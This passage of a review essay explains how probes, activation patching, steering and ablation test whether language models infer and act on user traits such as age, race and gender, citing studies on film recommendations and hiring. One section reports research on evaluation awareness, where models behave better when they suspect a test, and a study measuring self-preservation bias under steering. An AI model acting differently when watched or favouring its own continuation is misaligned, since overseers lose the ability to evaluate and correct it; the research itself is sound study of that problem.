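4. Training adjusts A and B until the student's answers match those the model gave after reading the chat. The models themselves stay fixed.

The student never sees the chat, so everything it learns about this particular user has to pass through the 128 numbers.

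To test whether traits can be read from the user vector, Holmov and colleagues trained linear probes on it to predict the model's answers about each trait. They scored the probes with macro-F1, which gives rare groups as much weight as common ones and is 1 for a perfect probe. Random vectors scored 0.32. To test writing, they added the difference between the average vectors of two groups, such as "male" and "female", to the model's activations. The flip rate is the share of the model's multiple-choice answers about the trait that changed as a result.

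| Model | Reading score: user vector | Reading score: all activations | Flip rate: user vector | Flip rate: all activations | Flip rate: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The user vector loses little of the information that a probe can read, and it steers the model much better than the difference between average activations does. But the steering comparison favours the user vector, because A and B were trained to change these same multiple-choice answers and the difference between averages was not. The result shows that the method can effectively change what the model says about a user, but not that the model normally uses the same mechanism. Where the vector enters does matter, since the trained B beat a random matrix on 85 of 86 pairs of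 groups for Llama, though on only 62 for Qwen.

Steering one trait also affected others. In Llama, an average of 37% of answers about other traits flipped, more than the 21% of target answers that flipped when the researchers steered with all the activations. Some of this could be reasonable inference. For example, a user who seems poorer may also seem less likely to have gone to university. But if editing a user's age changes the films the model recommends, the cause may be another trait that changed with it. The paper gives examples in which the user vector alters a film recommendation or a story's protagonist, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. In a separate test on Llama, shifting the inferred intent from adversarial to benign made the model refuse harmful requests less often.

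The vectors for different users were also very similar, with an average cosine similarity to their centre of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. The centre corresponds to a male, European, middle-income and apolitical user. A reading of "male" could therefore be a default rather than an inference from the chat, so researchers need a baseline for readings, as they do for answers.

### From stated traits to natural conversations

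Holmov and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on stated traits work on natural conversations. They put a statement such as "I don't have much money" before an unrelated task, trained probes on the resulting activations, and applied them to both kinds of conversation. For the natural conversations, they again used the model's own description of the user as the correct answer.

| Model | Trained on statements, tested on statements | Trained on statements, tested on natural chats | Trained on natural chats, tested on natural chats |
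|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

A score of about 0.4 is only slightly better than chance (0.34). Holmov and colleagues conclude that stated traits produce different representations from those that arise naturally.

The fall may have a simpler cause, because the researchers used only four fixed statements for each group and tested the probes on new tasks, not new statements. A probe could score 0.99 by recognizing those statements, which would not help it in a natural chat. The probes trained on natural chats scored between 0.58 and 0.72 on the statements, so the two kinds of representation seem to partly overlap.

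Either explanation is a reason to be cautious about probes tested only on text much like their training data. For instance, Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes reached 100% on introductions, but this doesn't show how well they work after six rounds of chat about food and hobbies.

### Descriptions of activations in words

All these methods start with a list of traits or a question. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to investigate Claude's unexpected Russian replies needs neither. It is a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The researchers measure it as the fraction of variance explained:

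FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error / average squared distance from the mean)

Always guessing the mean vector scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Both copies first train on summaries of text by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings their score to 0.3 or 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A false description could still allow good reconstruction if the two copies developed a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. They also tested the tool on facts that a reader could infer from the text, such as a user's gender or occupation, and the descriptions became more informative during training.

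The descriptions still contain many false details, and further training didn't make these less common. Themes are more reliable than specifics. For example, a description of a passage about Korean history might correctly identify the dynasty but name a source the passage never mentions. Claims that recur at several nearby tokens are also more likely to be true. In five chats where Claude switched languages, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language it later used and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

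These checks work for claims about the text, but nobody can look up whether Claude had inferred that a user spoke Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced the same problem when they studied whether Claude suspected it was being tested. They changed the circumstances in ways that should raise or lower this suspicion, such as making a test more realistic, and the descriptions generally changed as expected. Researchers could similarly strengthen or weaken the cues to a user's age and see whether the descriptions change accordingly.

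Editing a description of a model's activations can test whether what it describes affects the model's output. Claude was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. Claude ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

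These descriptions have the advantage of being produced without a question that might suggest an answer. A decoder asked whether the user speaks Russian might guess "yes", and a model asked the same thing can reread the chat and make a new inference. The describing copy sees only one activation vector, although it could still add its own inference. A description also doesn't establish influence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood points out that a description may mention something that influenced the model without showing whether this changed the outcome.

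### Readable before it has an effect

A trait may be easy to read from a model's activations long before it affects the model's answers, if it ever does. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) looked for this gap in Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved at different stages of training. The experiment used six model sizes, eight training stages and four simple tasks with known answers.

After 1,000 training steps, probes could identify the correct answer almost perfectly at every model size, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The models' own answers took much longer to improve. The largest model started at 0.52, barely better than guessing, and passed 0.9 only at the last stage.

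Xun then steered each model along its probe's direction and compared the effect with steering in random directions. The probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed answers the wrong way. It helped in the remaining one, but the benefit had disappeared by the next stage.

The evidence is limited to narrow tasks and one simple kind of intervention, and a smaller replication on OLMo 2 found the same pattern only weakly. At the two largest sizes, the measurement noise was about twice the biggest effect found anywhere, so the experiment could have missed small effects. Still, the experiment shows that a probe can be nearly perfect without providing a way to control the model.

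A model may also use a trait even if steering along a probe's direction has no effect. Suppose a user's apparent age raises two activations, *a* and *b*, by 1 point each. Across similar chats, *a* has a standard deviation of 0.1 and *b* has one of 2. If they vary independently, the best probe weights each by the inverse of its variance, which is 100 for *a* and 0.25 for *b*. Steering along the probe's direction then changes *a* but barely changes *b*. If the model uses only *b* to choose films, its list stays the same, even though the user's apparent age affects it.

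## How can one test that the stored knowledge causes the answer?

To find out whether a model uses a trait that a probe can read, researchers change the model's activations while it runs and see whether its answer changes. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. For the film example, they would take these steps:

1. Run the model on the chat about homework and curfews, and save its activations at one layer and token.
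2. Run it on the neutral chat and note the films it suggests.
3. Run it on the neutral chat again, but replace the activations at that layer and token with the saved ones before the model continues.

If the films shift towards high-school comedies, the copied activations are sufficient to produce at least part of the effect, because nothing else in that run came from the curfew chat. Copying activations from the neutral chat into the curfew chat tests whether the activations they replace are necessary. If high-school comedies then become rarer, the effect partly depended on the replaced activations.

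Steering also tests sufficiency, by adding a direction to the activations. Researchers may add more of the direction than any real chat would produce, so steering shows how the model can respond to it, not how it normally does. Ablation tests necessity by removing a direction.

### How much of the effect passes through the activations?

Suppose 40% of the titles a model suggests after the curfew chat are stereotypically teenage, compared with 20% after the neutral chat. The total effect of the cues is 20 percentage points. When researchers patch the curfew chat's activations into the neutral run, the share rises to 32%. The mediated effect, the part that passes through the patched activations, is then:

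32% − 20% = 12 percentage points

12 / 20 = 60% of the total effect

The other 8 points reach the answer by another route, for example through other tokens. Patching in the opposite direction can give a different percentage. If the model stores the user's apparent age in two places and can use either, overwriting one may barely change the films, even though that one would be enough by itself.

The percentage also depends on where researchers patch. A model computes its next token from the last token's activations at the final layer, so copying all of those activations always transfers 100% of the effect on the next token, whatever those activations represent. Patching an earlier layer or a single direction is more informative.

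Outsiders can't patch most commercial models because they have no access to the activations. Jin and colleagues proposed a substitute called indirect intervention. To influence what a model infers about a user's background, they rewrite a question from one group's style into another's, keeping the meaning the same, and compare the answers across many such pairs. If the answers are ratings, they randomly flip the signs of the differences thousands of times and count how often the average is as large as the real one. If the answers are free text, they score the similarity of each pair of answers and test whether the typical score falls below a set threshold.

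Indirect intervention estimates only the total effect. It also assumes that the rewrite changes nothing else that matters, which is plausible when "color" becomes "colour" but less so when the rewrite is full of slang.

### Tracing film recommendations to activations

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested five small open models with an experiment much like the film example. GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of matched dialogues. In each dialogue, a simulated user exchanged five messages with an assistant, then asked for only the titles and years of five films. One version contained a cue in every user message, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the phrase "no cap" or a question about playground games. The neutral version covered the same topics but replaced the cues with neutral details. The cues suggested one of nine groups (three racial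 groups, two genders and four age groups), but no dialogue named the group.

The researchers measured how much the plots of the recommended films differed between the two versions. They also had GPT-4o label films associated with each group, and compared the share of such films in the two lists. A human annotator agreed with 93% of the labels for race and 83% for gender, but only 63% for age. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child shifted the recommendations of all five models, while cues suggesting a white user did not shift those of any model.

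To locate the effect, the researchers patched the last token's activations from the cued dialogue into the neutral one, a layer at a time, and measured how the probabilities for the next token changed:

mediated share = 1 − (distance between patched and cued) / (distance between neutral and cued)

For each group, they kept the ten layers with the highest shares. At these layers, they subtracted the neutral dialogue's activations from the cued dialogue's and used the length of the resulting vector to measure how much the cues had changed the model's internal state. Dialogues with a larger internal change usually had a larger change in films. The strongest correlation was 0.87, for Llama 3 8B with cues that suggested an Asian user. For cues that suggested a Black user, the correlation with the share of associated films was between 0.72 and 0.85 in all five models. Cues that suggested a white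 user had no clear effect on the films, and their correlation with the change in plots never exceeded 0.34.

These correlations don't show that the models inferred anyone's race. A mention of Kwanzaa could bring up films about Black families simply because the subjects are related, just as homework might bring up school films. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this. They tested whether the cue affects activations and whether those activations affect behaviour, but they don't claim that the model infers the user's identity along the way.

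Yan and colleagues also combined cues to two traits, such as race and gender. The change in film plots was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the changes from each trait's cues alone. Part of this shortfall may come from the measure itself, because almost any change to a dialogue alters the films somewhat. Suppose each trait's cues produce a distance of 0.3, but any change of wording would produce 0.2 of that. The two distances sum to 0.6, but if the real effects add up perfectly, the combined cues produce a distance of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4, which is 33% less. They appear to have added the distances without subtracting this noise. In a separate test that did subtract the neutral result, the shares of associated films differed from the sum of the separate effects in only 3 of 180 comparisons.

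Both sets of cues affected the models' activations. The researchers tried to reconstruct the change in activations for two traits together from the changes for each trait alone. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the average was 0.65 using both single-trait changes and 0.44 using only the better one. The fit fell to about 0.1 when they used changes from a different dialogue.

### What happens when researchers remove the direction?

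Yan and colleagues then averaged the change in activations across dialogues to get one direction for each trait, and ablated it in three of the models while they wrote their recommendations. If *h* is the activations and *v* is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, the new activations are:

h′ = (I − αvvᵀ)h

The identity matrix I leaves the activations unchanged, and vvᵀh is the part of them that lies along *v*. The formula subtracts α times that part. If the activations extend 3 units along *v*, an α of 1 leaves 0, which removes that part exactly. An α of 5 leaves 3 − 15 = −12, which is four times as strong as the original and points the other way. Many of the paper's main results use an α of 5, so they show the effect of reversing and amplifying the signal rather than removing it.

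The difference matters, as these results from dialogues with cues to two traits show. The figures are changes in the share of films associated with the trait, in percentage points:

| Model and target trait | Exact removal (α = 1) | Most effective strength | Prompt to ignore the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, race (with age cues) | −5.9 | −13.0 | −4.9 |
| Mistral 7B, gender (with race cues) | −0.9 | −16.9 | +2.2 |
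| Llama 3 8B, race (with gender cues) | −1.7 | −3.0 | +2.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, gender (with race cues) | +2.7 | +1.4 | −7.6 |

The largest reduction in the study, Mistral's result for gender, almost disappears with exact removal. The paper reports that ablation outperformed the prompt by up to 9.2 times in Qwen. That figure comes from the change in film plots at an α of 5, and it is large mainly because the prompt had hardly any effect in that test (0.006, compared with 0.055 for ablation). In Llama, the prompt reduced the share of associated films more than ablation did in four of six tests.

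Removing any direction might disturb a model, so the researchers also removed random ones. This is a weak control, because activations usually extend so little along a random direction that removing it changes almost nothing. They therefore added a stricter control, a random change of the same size as the real one. In this run, exact removal of Qwen's direction for race lowered the share of associated films by 6.0 points, while the stricter control raised it by 0.9. Exact removal also changed the film plots about five times as much as the control did. This is the study's best evidence that part of the effect depends on a particular direction. At an α of 5, even the random change altered the plots, so some of the effect at that strength is probably general disruption.

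Ablation often failed to isolate a single trait. The share of films associated with the target trait fell significantly in 7 of 18 tests, and in only 3 of those did the share for the other trait stay the same. Removing race in Qwen also reduced the share of films associated with the user's age by 10.4 points. Ablation had little effect on general ability, with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, changing by at most 0.6 points with exact removal and 2.8 points at an α of 5.

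### Hiring decisions

If a model infers a trait, a direction found with one kind of cue should also work when a different kind of cue conveys the same trait. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this on models that screened job applicants. The résumés differed only in the applicants' names, which suggested a Black or white person, or a man or a woman. Each prompt also contained one of four warnings against bias.

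In a simple set-up, the warnings seemed to work, and the models invited Black and white applicants to interview at almost the same rate. The researchers then added a real company's name, location and description of its culture. When these details came from Meta's careers page, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps in those three disappeared when the models had to reason before deciding, but bias returned when the prompt also told models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this last test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly all candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing Meta's statements about diversity made little difference.

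On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either trait, so the influence was silent by the chain-of-thought criterion.

To edit the activations of four open models, Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender in a separate set of invented scenarios. They first tried setting the activations along these directions to zero, but this left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers. Zero may be far from any normal value. Suppose activations along the gender direction average 10 for men and 14 for women. Setting them to 0 puts every applicant well outside both groups, whereas the midpoint, 12, is close to what the model usually processes. The researchers therefore moved each activation to the midpoint *b* along the direction *u*:

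v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here *v* is the original activations and v·u is how far they extend along *u*. This edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. The same edit greatly reduced this preference, although the researchers had found the direction without using colleges. "Morehouse" shares no words with a typical Black name, so the model probably represents both as signs of race. Colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, but scenarios that varied only race and gender would be unlikely to produce a direction for prestige.

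Yan and colleagues have weaker evidence of the same kind. They repeated their ablation using directions from dialogues in which users stated their identity. Ablating these directions reduced the effect of the implicit cues in all nine comparisons, but in eight of them the reduction was smaller than with the original directions. Stated and implied identity therefore seem to share part of their representation in these models.

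Even if the edit closes the gap between groups, the model may not decide as it would without the information. The self-blinding experiments showed this problem with prompts. Here, the midpoint between "Black" and "white" might not match the model's state when it knows nothing about race. One could check this by using a résumé with neither name nor college as a blinded baseline. In settings without bias, the edit changed the overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 percentage points, so any general shift was probably small.

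### Suspicion of being tested

The same methods can show whether a model uses other knowledge that nobody asked it to use, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. A model with this suspicion, known as evaluation awareness, may behave better in safety tests than with real users. Anthropic has investigated this since its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report for a model released in 2025. The company suppresses a model's internal representations of being tested and checks whether the model's behaviour gets worse.

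Anthropic repeated the procedure on Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the results, reports that suppression made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions but had only limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Some of the model's refusals therefore seem to have depended on the suppressed representations. But a prompt that looks like a safety test also looks like a message from a malicious user. If suppression also made the model less suspicious of the user, it could have weakened refusals even if the model treats tests and real requests alike.

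In a later system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the newest figures, which are for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of safety tests, and a judge model scored whether awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair because the scores depend on an interpretation of internal states, and only an intervention can show whether the model would have chosen differently if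 it had not suspected a test.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared reading and steering in open models. They derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". In each of six models, the direction at its best layer distinguished test questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign that it suspected a test, and the direction barely predicted which answers did show suspicion.

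When the researchers steered four of the models towards "evaluator", the models mentioned tests more, and the average score rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction is therefore enough to make a model talk about being tested. The steering experiment didn't measure honesty, so it doesn't show that the direction normally affects how honestly the model answers. Steering the other way couldn't show much either, because the scores were already close to zero.

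*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) raises the further difficulty that different ways of thinking about a test can affect behaviour differently. A model might be more willing to comply if it believes the test measures its abilities than if it believes the test checks its ethics. Suppressing all awareness of tests at once could mix these effects or cancel them out.

### Can an intervention create the effect it measures?

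Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that patching can open a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs the number it receives. It turns an input *x* into three activations, (x, 0, x), and combines them:

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The activation h₁ varies with the input but has no effect, while h₂ could have an effect but is always 0. Suppose researchers run the network on 1 and patch in the activations from an input of 5, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the patch uses the difference in h₁ to switch on h₂, which is never active in a normal run, but the researchers might wrongly conclude that the direction carries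 the input.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar result in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model completed sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives something to someone. The correct answer is "Mary", the name that the sentence doesn't repeat. They trained a direction in one component to make the model prefer "John". Patching along that direction reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by 47%, but patching the entire component slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect later computation, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They consider such illusions less likely in the residual stream, the main set of activations that each layer reads and adds to. A direction there reversed the model's preference and kept most of its effect after the same removal.

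In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this check can also reject a correct direction. In the tiny network, h₃ carries the input, and patching it changes the output from 1 to 5. But if researchers first remove the part of the h₃ direction that can't affect the output, the patched output is only 1.8, so h₃ looks like an illusion too. Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the suspect direction changed the model's preferred name at most 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already argued against this objection that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one can matter without changing the outcome by itself.

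The objection to the check is convincing, but a simpler comparison still supports Makelov and colleagues. If one direction in a component has a large effect but copying the whole component has none, the direction's effect probably doesn't occur in normal runs. This risk is greatest when researchers train a direction to change the output, as Holmov and colleagues did with their user vector. Yan and colleagues, like Karvonen and Marks, instead used differences between average activations, which lowers the risk.

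Interventions can also push activations far outside their usual range. When Heidari and colleagues steered strongly, Qwen3-32B sometimes returned empty answers. Steering in the opposite direction as well can help reveal less obvious damage. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a test on Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which showed a self-preservation bias in 33.2% of cases without steering. The rate fell to 22.4% when the model was steered against awareness of being tested, and to 27.0% when it was steered towards it. The fall in both directions suggests disruption or chance, whereas a test in only one direction might have suggested that a change in awareness was the cause.

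### Why steering can fail even when a model uses the trait

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why the same direction can have a strong effect in one place and none in another. They measure the total probability that a model gives to words that express a concept, and show that for a small push along a direction:

change in probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

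Capacity is how much the push changes the model's output overall. Alignment is the correlation between those changes and the words that express the concept. Responsiveness depends on how likely those words already are. If their total probability is *q*, it equals √(q(1 − q)). If high-school comedies have a probability of 20%, responsiveness is 0.40, but at 0.1% it is only 0.03. With the same capacity and alignment, the push would raise their probability about 13 times as much at 20% as at 0.1%. Steering a model towards "teenager" may therefore do little while it writes "Here are five", but affect its choice when it starts a title.

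Shafran and Geva tested this with 50 concepts in four models. Compared with cases where capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering towards a concept made it less likely. The best direction also depended on the text, as a direction that was ideal in one context had at most 40% of the best possible alignment in another.

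A failed steering test is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a trait. The same problem may explain some of Xun's results, in which probes read the answer almost perfectly but steering along their directions had no clear effect. When Shafran and Geva restricted their probes to directions with high capacity, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while the probes' accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

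### Removing an effect without removing the knowledge

Ablation can remove a trait's influence on the answer while the trait remains elsewhere in the activations. Yan and colleagues note that they measured only the recommended films and didn't check whether a probe could still identify the user's group after ablation. Their causal test doesn't depend on that check. If exactly removing a direction reduces the effect and a random change of the same size doesn't, the direction contributed to the answer.

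To show that the model no longer has information about the user's age, researchers would have to train a new probe on the activations after ablation, since the old one might depend only on the direction they removed. If the new probe still identifies teenagers, the model could use the remaining information for another request, such as one for books.

The information that remains after an ablation can also hide a trait's importance. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that some parts of a model become active only when researchers disable another part. If such a backup takes over, the model may keep suggesting high-school comedies even though it normally relies on the direction the researchers removed.

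## What follows when behaviour, report and internal state disagree?

Suppose a probe finds the user's age in a model's activations, the film list stays the same, and the model says it knows nothing about the user. These results are compatible because each method tests something different and has its own typical errors. The first two rows of the table below cover psychologists' methods, which compare what a model writes under different conditions. The last two cover interpretability methods, which read or change its internal state.

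| Method | Assumes | Needs | Can establish | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs plus a question about the trait | The inputs differ only in the cue, and the question asks about the knowledge that matters | Text | The cue changes the answer, and the model doesn't report the trait | The cue's wording changes the answer without any inference about the user | Too few runs to detect a small change |
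| Exclusion instruction | The model understands the instruction, which has no effect of its own | Text | The knowledge still shapes the answer when the user forbids it | Naming the trait brings it into the answer | Overcorrection hides the influence |
| Probe | The activations hold the trait in a form the probe can read | Activations | The activations carry information about the trait | The probe picks up a topic, a word or a default guess | The probe learned from text unlike the chats under test |
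| Patching, steering or ablation | The changed activations resemble those of a normal run | Activations that researchers can change | The changed activations affect the answer | The change opens a pathway that normal runs don't use | The direction is wrong, or the model has a backup |

Outsiders can use the first two methods on any chatbot but the last two only on open models. Much of the behavioural evidence therefore comes from large commercial models, and most of the internal evidence from small open ones. When two studies disagree, it may be because they tested different models.

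### A trait that a model infers but doesn't use

The LessWrong post *what gives you away how llms form opinions of you* describes a case in which the different kinds of evidence agree. Its author applied probes modelled on Chen and colleagues' to Llama 3.2 3B and changed one feature of a message at a time. When a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight, the probe gave "male" a probability of 0.88. Adding an emoji changed this to 0.90 for "female", and the reply focused more on anxiety and reassurance. When the author kept the emoji but steered the model back towards "male", the extra reassurance disappeared. This is only one message, and the steering overshot, raising the probe's probability for "male" to 0.998, so it may have removed more than the emoji had added.

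In August 2026, the same author published follow-up experiments on GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. The author first had the models write fiction, to check that they had stereotypes. When asked for characters in various jobs, the models made the surgeons and engineers men and the nurses and teachers women. In stories based only on a name, José earned about $42,000 and Wei about $111,000.

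The models mostly didn't apply these stereotypes to users. When José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha asked for help with a budget, the models assumed each of them earned $4,000 a month. Writing "I am a woman" changed the advice, but signing the same request with a woman's name did not. When users with different names described chest symptoms, all 40 responses told them to take the symptoms seriously and seek evaluation.

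To test whether the models were inferring anything about these users, the author created two users whose chats hinted at their social class over several turns. One mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both asked the same salary question, and the author then asked the model what each user earned. Gemini estimated the first user's income at $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000, a roughly tenfold gap. But the salaries it had recommended were about $147,500 and $145,000, a gap of about 2%. Claude's answers showed the same general pattern. GPT declined to estimate an income but did identify Aspen and boarding school as cues.

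The samples were small. The salary comparison used two invented users, and the 40 medical responses covered at least six names, so there were at most about seven responses per name on average. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* found that recommended salaries varied by up to $20,000 between conversations, so a gap of $2,500 could easily be chance. Still, two users are enough to show that Gemini's advice didn't closely follow its income estimates, because proportional advice would have differed about tenfold.

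It is less clear that Gemini had inferred the users' wealth when it gave the advice. It may have done so only when the author asked, by going back over the chat, in which case it lacked the knowledge earlier rather than ignoring it. A probe applied at the end of the salary question could help distinguish these explanations, but outsiders can't run one on Gemini.

The model was more likely to recommend romance to a user who wrote "hii 😊 looking for a book rec!!" and science fiction and thrillers to one who asked bluntly. When the author asked the model to describe the first user, it consistently guessed a woman, sometimes citing the emoji or the writing style. Its travel advice focused more on safety and wellness for users who seemed feminine, and more on adventure, surfing and nightlife for users who seemed masculine. Sometimes it recommended similar destinations to both groups and only the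 reasons differed.

The author points out that gender may not explain the change in books, because emojis also seem whimsical. A cheerful message could call for a cheerful book, whoever sent it. One could separate the two explanations by keeping the emoji and having the user mention being a man.

The author guesses that training has left the stereotypes in place but taught models not to apply them where this would look like discrimination, as in salary or medical advice. Another possibility is that a request for a book has many equally good answers, so a slight influence is enough to change the choice. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar limit for steering. Steering models towards "unknown" made them decline factual questions 18 to 44 percentage points more often when they would otherwise have been wrong with little confidence, but only 2 to 5 points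 more often when they would have been confidently wrong.

An earlier result conflicts with the idea that career advice is protected. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, put a user's favourite sports in GPT-5's context as a remembered fact and had it recommend either a stereotypically male job or a stereotypically female one. GPT-5 chose the stereotypically male job 82.7% of the time when the sports were associated with men and 62.5% when they were associated with women. A forced choice between two jobs may bring out a preference that open-ended advice would not. A sport may also suggest certain jobs regardless of who plays it, which is the same kind of confound as with the emoji.

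### The answers change, but no probe finds the trait

If film lists change after the curfew chat and a probe can't find the user's age, the model may be reacting to words such as "homework" without inferring an age. Or it may have inferred an age that the probe missed. For example, Holmov and colleagues trained probes on stated traits, and those probes did only slightly better than chance on natural chats.

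A probe can also fail because too few chats contain a cue. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes a gender probe that scores a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". The same probe scores 0.70 on realistic text, where about seven in ten sentences don't mention gender. On a sample of 100 sentences with even fewer mentions, it scores 0.55, which is indistinguishable from guessing. An auditor who saw only the last score might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent gender.

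Hai and Li derive the smallest share of texts that must contain a cue for a test to detect it:

smallest share ≈ 2.05 × (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

Here *n* is the number of texts and *s* is the distance between the two groups' activations in standard deviations, much like d′. The values z₁ and z₂ set the accepted error rates. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, they add up to 2.49. With 400 chats and an *s* of 1, the smallest detectable share is 2.05 × 2.49 / 20, or about 26%. If only one chat in ten contains a cue to age, a chance-level score gives almost no information about the model, so researchers should conclude that the test was underpowered, not that the effect is absent. This matters most for natural conversations, since researchers can put a cue in every chat they write themselves.

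The activations may also hold the trait in a form that a linear probe can't read. A more flexible probe might find it, but *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a flexible enough probe can produce a positive result by itself. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) suggests that steering is unlikely to work in such cases. Patching avoids the problem, because researchers can copy all the activations at a layer without knowing how they represent age. If this changes the films, the copied activations carry whatever made the difference, which could still be the topic of homework rather than age.

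### When steering and natural cues disagree

The August 2026 experiments also included three small open models. Steering them towards higher socioeconomic status raised their salary recommendations by 141%. But *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* tested other open models on real conversations, and recommended salaries never differed by more than $883 between any two groups of users. Evidently, steering a model along a direction can change its answers a lot even when ordinary chats barely move it in that direction.

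Steering may also put the model in a state that no chat would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a model has two activations, and those from normal chats all fall within a circle of radius 1 around their average, (0, 0). One chat gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first number from the first chat into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, although each number is normal by itself. They found that several common methods cause such departures from normal activations, including simple shifts along the difference between two averages.

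Some departures from normal activations are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others activate pathways that normal runs don't use. If steering changes the model's choice of films and real cues don't, researchers should first reduce the steering until it changes the activations only as much as real cues do. If the effect disappears, the original result is evidence of what the model could do, but not of what it does with users.

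Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, report the opposite disagreement, in which prompts change a model's answers but steering doesn't. People tend to take more risk while a loss is still open than after it is settled. Language models' choices also depended on how prompts described earlier gains and losses, but they didn't follow the human pattern. In one model, Gemma 3 4B, a direction derived from 756 pairs of prompts distinguished open from settled outcomes, even in new prompts. But steering along it left the median wager unchanged at every strength, and the average wager rose slightly whichever way they steered.

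The direction at first seemed to predict wagers: an increase of one standard deviation along it went with a wager 84 Swiss francs higher, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. After Walsh and Barkett controlled for the prompts' subject, source and other features, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. With activations, as with film lists, the topic can therefore explain what looks like an effect of the trait.

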